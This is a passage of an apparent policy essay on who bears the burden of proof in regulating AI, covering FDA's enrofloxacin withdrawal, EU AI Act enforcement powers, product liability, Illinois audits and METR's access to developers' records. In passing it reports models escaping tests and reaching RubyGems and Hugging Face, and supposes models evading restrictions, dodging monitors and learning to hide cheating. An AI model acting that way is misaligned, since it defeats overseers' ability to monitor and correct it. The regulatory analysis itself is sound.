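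The resulting rule divides the burdens much as US law does for cancelling a pesticide's registration. FDA must first produce new evidence that provides a reasonable basis for serious questions about a drug's safety. The maker must then prove that the drug is safe, or FDA withdraws its approval. FDA has to show actual danger only if it relies on a separate ground for withdrawal, that the drug is unsafe. The 2005 decision on enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold for chickens and turkeys, shows what evidence can meet each burden.

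Farmers gave enrofloxacin to a whole poultry house at once through the drinking water. The drug treated the sick birds, but it also killed most of the flock's *Campylobacter*, bacteria that usually don't harm poultry but are a leading cause of food poisoning in people. The few *Campylobacter* that happened to resist the drug survived and multiplied. They also resisted ciprofloxacin, a closely related drug that doctors use for severe food poisoning.

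FDA knew about this danger when it approved enrofloxacin in October 1996. European research had already suggested a link between using such drugs in poultry and resistant infections in people, but industry representatives had assured FDA that American farms were different. FDA limited enrofloxacin to treatment under a vet's prescription and helped set up a national system to monitor resistance. That system later supplied some of the most important evidence against the drug.

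FDA's veterinary centre proposed to withdraw approval in October 2000. It put together a chain of evidence:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the drug produce resistant bacteria in birds? | In an experiment, resistance appeared within 24 hours of treatment and lasted for the rest of the flock's life. Researchers detected none in untreated birds. |
| Is resistance common in ordinary flocks? | The resistant share of *Campylobacter* from chickens rose from 9.4% in 1998 to 17.6% in 2001. |
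| Do the bacteria reach shops? | Researchers in Minnesota found resistant *Campylobacter* on 20% of the chicken products they tested. |
| Do people catch them from poultry? | Genetic typing linked strains on Minnesota chicken to infections that residents had caught within the United States. |
| Does resistance make the illness worse? | Among Minnesota patients who took drugs of this class, diarrhoea typically lasted 10 days with resistant bacteria and 7 days with others. |

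The centre used such data to estimate that about 8,700 Americans caught a resistant infection from chicken in 1998 and were ill for longer because their treatment worked less well. The plausible range was about 4,800 to 14,400.

The evidence had two weaknesses, and Bayer attacked both. Several comparisons of how long people were ill were not statistically significant, and nobody knew how many bacteria it takes to make someone ill. FDA's commissioner answered that the evidence did not have to demonstrate harm and that, taken together, it raised serious questions.

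Bayer also argued that evidence about a danger FDA already knew about in 1996 could not be "new". The commissioner decided that evidence is new if someone produced or discovered it after the approval, whatever it shows. He added that Bayer would lose even under its own definition, because FDA had expected the restrictions on use to control the danger and the later data showed that they had not.

Bayer then had to prove that enrofloxacin was safe. Its experts reanalysed the studies of how long patients were ill, but the commissioner found that they had not explained their methods well enough for anyone to check the results. One expert relied on answers to questions that were not in the study's questionnaire.

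Bayer's other main argument was that a ban would make people sicker. Without enrofloxacin, Bayer said, more birds would be sick and uneven in size, processing machines would tear more of their intestines, and more bacteria would end up on the meat. This argument depended on a study in which no bird had received the drug. On two of the five days of tests, the healthier flocks carried more *Campylobacter* than the sick ones. The commissioner concluded that Bayer had not met its burden, and the withdrawal took effect on 12 September 2005.

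In AVMA's *FDA stops use of enrofloxacin for bacterial infections in poultry* (2005), American veterinarians objected that farmers used the drug in under 1% of chickens, when serious disease threatened a flock, and that the few alternatives were less effective. The objection is reasonable as policy, but the commissioner held that the law, which requires a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from food from treated animals, did not let him weigh such benefits. A patient who takes a risky medicine also gets its benefit, but a person who eats treated chicken risks exposure to resistant bacteria without receiving the treatment. People harmed by an AI-assisted attack may likewise gain nothing from the model that helped the attacker.

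FDA both brought the case and decided it, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5. But Bayer saw the evidence, cross-examined witnesses before a separate judge within the agency, and received detailed written reasons that it could challenge in court. The process took almost five years, and enrofloxacin stayed on sale throughout. FDA's lighter burden made its case easier to win but did not make the procedure quick. US law allows the health secretary to suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, as the government did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

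An AI law could copy the two steps and require faster hearings. If a regulator had approved a model because it expected the safeguards to hold, a bypass that others could reproduce would be new evidence, even if everyone had known that bypasses were possible. Under such a law, the government in the Fable 5 dispute would first have had to show that Amazon's report raised a serious question about the safeguards. Anthropic could have answered that weaker models produced the same results. If that answer failed, Anthropic would have had to prove that the model was safe. The outcome would then have depended heavily on whether "safe" meant a reasonable certainty of no harm or safeguards that nobody could ever bypass.

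### The cost of keeping drugs off the market

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law did more harm than good. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports that Peltzman also estimated that the law and FDA's procedures had doubled the cost of developing a drug and, by reducing competition, raised consumers' bills by $50 million a year. He put the net cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300–400 million a year. Yet he estimated that ineffective drugs were just as common among new products as before.

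The fall in new drugs was real, but the law was probably not its only cause. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though the decline was smaller. The estimate of lost benefits is even less certain, because Peltzman valued drugs largely by how much people bought and what they paid. Sales are a poor measure of benefit if patients and doctors cannot tell whether a drug works. Expert panels later reviewed drugs that FDA had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 such products ineffective, so many drugs that did not work had stayed on the market for years.

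Peltzman's broader point is still important. Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one, because doctors can often identify a patient whom an approved drug has harmed, but seldom one who died because a good drug arrived two years late. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since a disaster involving an approved model would be much easier to see than the benefits people missed because they could not use a model.

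Later research suggests that some of this harm can be avoided without moving the burden of proof. A 1992 law let FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The makers of the main Covid vaccines still had to run large controlled trials first.

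In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. Hiring more reviewers is a safer way to shorten the queue than hurrying them.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether the drug model would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which companies must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides, at least partly from the results, whether to license the product. They conclude that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

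Drug approval is difficult to apply to AI models. A model, unlike a pill, can change after approval, so it is hard to define the product. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the worst harms, so it is unclear which experiments would measure them. Harms may also spread well beyond the person using the model. Several companies may share responsibility for one system, because one trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public.

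The enrofloxacin case suggests that harms that spread can sometimes be managed. Resistant bacteria travelled from farms to people who had never used the drug, which no trial on a single flock could have measured. The FDA monitored the wider population after approval and then moved the burden to Bayer. But it had years to collect the data, and the harm grew gradually. If a model helped someone carry out one catastrophic attack, there might be no such warning.

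Defining the product seems harder. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that draws on Carpenter and Ezell's work, notes that FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. Those devices have specific medical uses, so FDA can ask whether a device detects a particular disease accurately. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses to test.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. *Certified Safe* is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, but it lists preparations that governments should make first. Drug regulation also developed gradually. For 24 years before Congress required FDA approval, companies had to file safety data and wait for a possible objection. An AI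 law could begin with the same filing and waiting period while testers work out what an approval should require.

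## The European Union's AI Act and product liability rules

An AI company can release a model in the European Union without prior approval, but under the EU's AI Act of 2024 it must give officials documents, answer their questions, and sometimes provide access to the model itself. The Act divides the burden of proof differently for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" systems with a particular use, such as sorting job applications. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people demand evidence from a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

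### The presumption that a large model is risky

The Act puts extra duties on developers, which it calls providers, of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale. Providers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion words or fragments takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

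*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. For example, it might show that a wasteful training run produced a much weaker model than the computing power suggests. The Commission must reject arguments that fail to demonstrate the exception, so the provider has the burden of persuasion.

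Below the threshold, the Commission can still designate a model as posing a systemic risk, but it bears the burden of justifying the decision with criteria such as the model's abilities and its number of business users. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer "objective, detailed and new reasons".

The presumption obliges the provider to produce evidence about the model's safety even if nobody has raised a doubt, but it doesn't keep the model off the market. Most leading developers produce this evidence by following the EU's code of practice, which calls for a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. Developers send the report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notes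 that following the code creates no presumption of compliance, so a company that signs the code may still have to defend its safeguards.

### What the Commission must show

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The table lists its main powers over general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance |
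| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| Require safeguards against a systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Block the model before formal proceedings begin (2026 procedural rules) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage, and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act |

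A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses to provide information, grant access or comply with a measure under Article 93 risks a fine. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

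The first two powers require no suspicion of wrongdoing, much like the FTC's power over the salt companies. *Article 91* requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information. *Article 92* also requires it to give reasons when it requests access to a model. The Commission must try to get enough information before requesting access to check compliance, but it can skip that step when investigating systemic risks.

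A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, but Article 90 requires it to explain its reasons. An academic with a reproducible jailbreak could report it to the panel, though the panel doesn't have to send an alert and the Commission doesn't have to act on one.

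The Act mentions access through the provider's programming interface and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows much broader access. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. They may also ask for everything the provider's employees can access. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would stop the provider from learning which tests they ran.

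The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand weights to answer a question that ordinary queries would answer. But when it needs the weights, it can demand them with no stronger suspicion than it would need for queries. The outside experts it appoints must follow security protocols. The regulation doesn't specify whether evaluators would work on the provider's machines or take a copy, and it doesn't require the Commission to show beforehand that it could keep a copy safe. This is a serious omission because a leak could do so much harm.

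Fines may not be enough to obtain the evidence. The Act doesn't tell the Commission to draw an adverse inference when a provider refuses access, and the Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation. A provider willing to pay the fine could therefore delay such an order by refusing. The Commission could still restrict or recall the model, since the Act sets no separate standard of evidence for doing so. But EU judges would probably expect strong grounds for such a drastic measure.

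The emergency power is the closest European equivalent to the order against Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak alone would not justify using it, because the Act doesn't require unbreakable safeguards. The Commission would need initial evidence that the provider had failed in a duty, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, and the EU treaties would require it to give reasons for its decision. Unlike Anthropic in June, a provider has a right to see the Commission's file, but only after it receives preliminary findings, which may come well after an emergency block. It then has at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the documents without redactions.

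### The first requests, and models still in testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one that carries the threat of a fine.

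In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered about their models' break-ins that summer, which affected Hugging Face among others, insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases". Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, so it could probably examine only a few models closely at a time.

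It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that breaks out before release. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. The Act's text supports both readings. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which supports the narrower reading. But a provider may have to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release.

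If the sceptics are right, the Act has the same gap as REACH's "no data, no market" rule. Even under the Commission's reading, a recall is little use against a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

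Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages.

### High-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if people use it for sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, or if it is a safety component of some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must prepare technical documents showing that it complies with the Act. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must demonstrate that compliance to the authority. The provider therefore has the burden of production from the start, and much of the burden of persuasion once an authority asks.

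National authorities also get full access to the documents and to the data that the provider used to train and test the system, as far as their work requires. Source code is harder to obtain. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements
- it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient

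Under the AI Act, an authority that finds a hiring tool gives older applicants lower scores must first look for the cause in the training data and run its own tests. It can demand the code only if those steps don't settle the question. This requirement to try other methods first resembles the "reasonable effort" that American patent owners must make before a court presumes that a rival used their process. It protects the provider's secrets without requiring the authority to prove discrimination before seeing the code.

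Oddly, these EU rules together protect a hiring tool's source code more strictly than a frontier model's weights. One defense is that a frontier model can do far more damage, so officials have more reason to look inside it. But a leak would also do more damage, which is an argument for stricter conditions on the weights.

A provider can claim that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The provider makes the judgement itself, but it must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in a public database. Under Article 80, an authority that has "sufficient reason to consider" the system high-risk must evaluate the classification. If the provider was wrong, it must bring the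 system into compliance or face a fine. It can also be fined if it misclassified the system to escape the rules.

The July amendments will make it harder for outsiders to notice when a provider wrongly labels a system low-risk. The original Act would have required providers to publish a short summary of why they considered a system low-risk, but the amendments deleted that requirement before it took effect. A campaign group will see which exemption a company claims, but not the argument for it. Authorities can ask for the full assessment even when they don't suspect a problem, so they could compensate by checking a random sample.

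These rules will have little practical effect for a while. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt until the provider significantly changes their design.

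The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers over applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. The office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a violation to open a formal investigation, but it can demand information and inspect offices before that. It can order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a violation but may not demand its case file. These inspections cover only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work elsewhere.

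### An injury caused by an AI product

The AI Act gives evidence to officials, while the Product Liability Directive gives it to people suing a manufacturer for harm they have suffered. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and each EU country has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The person suing doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

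Suppose Elena, who has diabetes, uses an app that went on sale in January 2027 and uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. One evening it recommends 14 units when her doctor's formula would give 6. She injects 14, loses consciousness and breaks her hip. The company says she must have entered the wrong meal. The company's servers kept a record of what she entered, but her phone did not.

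Elena sues and asks the court for those records. Under Article 9 of the directive, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, but she doesn't yet need to show that a defect is more likely than not. A screenshot of the recommended dose, her blood sugar readings and the hospital's report would probably be enough. The judge can then order the company to disclose the log of her calculation, tests of that version of the app and similar complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can limit who sees trade secrets. The company can also demand relevant evidence from Elena if it shows that the evidence is needed for its defence.

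If the company refuses to hand over the records, the court must presume that the app was defective. This is much stronger than a fine, because the company can lose the case for withholding them. Elena must still prove her injury and link it to the defect. The court presumes that link if the damage is typical of the defect, but a refusal doesn't show which defect the app had. This hardly matters for a dosing app, since an overdose typically causes dangerously low blood sugar, but it could matter a great deal for a general-purpose chatbot, which might be defective in hundreds of ways.

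If the company hands over the records, they might show that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, and the court would then presume a defect. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could eventually count as such rules, but they don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028, so Elena would have to rely on existing medical device law. The court would also presume a defect if the app had obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If it had recommended 140 units, for example, she might not have needed the company's records.

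The hardest case is when the company discloses everything but nobody can explain why the model chose 14. Article 10 then lowers Elena's burden if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. Under the directive's preamble, she need not explain how the AI works to show this difficulty. She could have an expert enter similar meals several hundred times and count the dangerous recommendations.

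The "likely" standard helps a claimant more in some countries than in others. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a much lower standard there. It may change little in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not".

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that Elena entered a meal twice the size. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence this takes. In German procedure, a party rebutting a legal presumption generally has to prove the opposite, so the burden of persuasion moves to the company. Under the American Rule 301, only the burden of production would move.

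The directive would help much less after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Only natural persons can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not. A developer could also argue that it never put the escaped model on the market. Gori told Soares that it is unclear whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be a sufficient defence, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it. An auditor who has suffered no damage also has no claim, even with a plausible suspicion.

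### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not cover the loss of a job opportunity because of a biased hiring tool. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that someone's fault caused harm. Before suing, a person with a plausible claim about a high-risk system could have asked the company for evidence and sought a court order if it refused. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that a proven fault had caused the AI's output.

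In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so that October. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made a third law unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected to the withdrawal. Virkkunen later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules because each country writes directives into its own law differently. This is equally true of the Product Liability Directive.

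The withdrawal left rejected job applicants with the EU's older discrimination laws. Under these laws, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. But the laws don't guarantee applicants access to the evidence they need to establish those facts. Galina Meister, a software engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her without an interview or an explanation. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it added that a national court could count the company's complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

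## Audits owed without any suspicion: Illinois, the White House accord and METR's access request

Galina Meister had to establish suspicious facts before any court would make the employer explain itself. A law can spare outsiders that step by requiring every large AI developer to undergo audits on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. But the developer can still object to each document the auditor requests, so the dispute shifts from grounds for suspicion to what the auditor may see. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require such audits of frontier developers, six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, and METR asked for access to developers' records of how their models misbehave.

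### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires an outside audit. Like California's SB 53, the Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, among other things (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

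The audit duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. At the current pace of releases, the models that caused the disputes of 2026 will be long out of date by then.

The developer hires the auditor, who must be an independent third party. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act also regulates how the auditor reports the results, how long the developer must keep them and what it must publish.

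Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with the right of access that Illinois gives auditors could have asked for the autonomy test results and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for accepting them.

However, the Act requires an audit of compliance, and developers choose most of the rules they must comply with, as in California. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. When Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January, he told Fortune (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" for working with outside experts.

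The penalties are small. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of turnover for refusing access to a model. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay, and would have more to fear from a published report stating that it had turned the auditor away.

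### Who decides what is reasonably necessary

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will investigate every attempt by a model to escape a test environment. The auditor asks for the logs of all such tests in the past year. The developer offers its incident reports instead, saying the logs would reveal how it trains its models. The reports would be enough if they were complete, but the auditor cannot check that without at least some of the logs.

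In practice the developer decides first, because it has the files. The auditor cannot sue under the Act, since only the attorney general can enforce it. But an auditor can resign, qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, as financial auditors do when a client restricts their work. This threat works in finance because lenders and investors insist on a clean opinion. It will have less effect on AI developers until their customers or insurers also ask for one.

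The attorney general could treat the refusal as a violation and ask a court to decide whether the logs were necessary. The court might well side with the auditor, because American courts readily enforce agencies' demands for relevant records. But the salt companies and the IRS's targets resisted such demands for years, and the next annual audit might already be over by the time a court ruled on the logs.

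A fairer and faster rule would presume that the auditor's request is necessary. The auditor would name the promise being audited and explain how the record bears on it. The developer would then have to hand over the record unless it could show that narrower evidence would answer the question equally well. The developer would bear the burden of persuasion because it knows what is in the files, while an auditor can hardly prove the value of a log that nobody outside the company has read.

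The presumption could encourage auditors to ask for too much, because a leak would do them little harm. The developer should therefore be able to choose a safer method of access, such as letting the auditor read the logs on the developer's own machines, but it should not be able to withhold sensitive records. If the audit report also had to list every refused request, the attorney general would know which refusals to investigate.

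Even a good rule for settling these disagreements would let the developer influence the audit's scope, because an auditor needs hardly any logs to check a vague promise. A legislature could limit that influence by listing records that every auditor must see, whatever the developer promises in its framework.

### Four levels of assurance

A law could also specify how deep an audit must go. In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, the developer gives auditors more access, and the auditors' conclusions deserve more confidence.

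At AAL-1, the developer gives auditors access to a particular system for a limited time, and the auditors take much of what the developer tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and can check more of the developer's statements themselves. AAL-3 requires still deeper access, to give high confidence in the findings. AAL-4, which is not yet feasible, requires continuous verification that works even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors.

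Much current practice falls short even of this scale's starting point. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that independent auditors typically get only the access that any paying customer has. The paper also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a safe model can come from a company with poor security. Its list of risks is broader than the catastrophic risks at the centre of the Illinois Act, and includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

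If Illinois required AAL-2, for instance, a developer could no longer argue that an auditor needed to see only the public product. The two could still disagree over whether "more non-public information" includes a particular log. An assurance level measures how thoroughly the auditors looked, so a company could have an AAL-2 audit that found serious problems. A company that advertises its level without the findings tells customers very little about safety.

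### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules.

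The accord set no dates. On 3 December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published the deadlines below, taken from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
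| End of December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on compliance |

None of these commitments gives the auditor access to anything. Each company chooses its auditor and negotiates a contract, so one auditor might read training logs while another reads only policy documents, and both companies would have met the deadline. The commitments also set no date for auditors to finish. Awkwardly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to check.

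The accord's main advantage over the Illinois Act is speed, since its auditors could be at work throughout 2027, before the first Illinois audit is due. US consumer law also forbids deceptive claims, so a company that broke its promise and falsely advertised an independent audit might face legal consequences. But that law would not help an auditor who had agreed to a contract that gave poor access.

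The companies could make the pledge much more useful by publishing the access terms of those contracts. Outsiders would then know whether an auditor who reported no problem in the logs had seen them.

### METR's request for the record

METR has been more specific about what an auditor needs. In a post of 14 October 2026, it proposed to assess a developer's models by first surveying the misbehaviour the company had already recorded, then testing whether that record understated the risk. It asked for internal transcripts (including those from training), earlier versions of models, and computing power. METR had separately asked for independent investigations after serious incidents, but a survey doesn't need an incident to justify it.

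A made-up example shows why the survey isn't enough by itself. Suppose a developer's models work through a million internal sessions in a month, and its monitoring software flags 300 in which a model tried to get around a restriction. METR could read all 300 and judge how serious they were, but to find out what the software had missed, it would also need sessions that weren't flagged. If it drew 2,000 of those at random and found four more attempts, the best estimate would be about 2,000 missed attempts, and the 300 flagged ones would be only about 13% of the total.

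The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases, and the plausible range is about 550 to 5,100 missed attempts. Even the low end is well above the 300 on record. A developer that offered only its incident reports would have withheld the most important evidence, perhaps without realising it.

The other items on METR's list help with misbehaviour that transcripts don't reveal. Earlier versions of a model matter because training can remove a bad tendency or teach the model to hide it. If an early version cheated openly and the final version appears not to, an auditor with access to both can test them in the same new situations and look for traces of the old behaviour in the final one. Auditors need processing capacity because rare behaviour takes many attempts to observe. If a model misbehaves once in 500 runs of a task, they need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least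 once. They would also need AI systems to help them read a million transcripts.

Earlier in the year, METR had tried out deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The four competitors agreed to similar access within a few weeks, although no law required it and no one had accused them of anything. That weakens any claim that such access is impractical, but each company could have declined.

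### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, gives the terms. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how it builds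 its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Under these terms, METR wouldn't have to show that each document was reasonably necessary before seeing it. The subject of the dispute would change again, from what the auditor may see to what it may tell others.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

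METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive access. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

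So the public saw all of the shallow review but only part of the deep one. This is unsurprising, because a shallow review contains fewer secrets to redact. Anthropic also had a plausible reason for its redactions, since a published recipe for faster AI research could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. But METR states that Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information from the assessment, whereas the terms announced in October allowed redactions only in a few narrow categories. The assessment may have come under a different agreement.

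METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which was an important protection. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the redacted evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. Illinois could usefully require the same disclosure in every published audit.

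Deep access also produced a disagreement that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Auditing without agreed standards

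Companies complain that mandatory audits would depend on auditors' subjective judgements. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold is a fair example. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence, and METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A company would have good reason to object if it could be fined whenever an auditor read ambiguous evidence differently.

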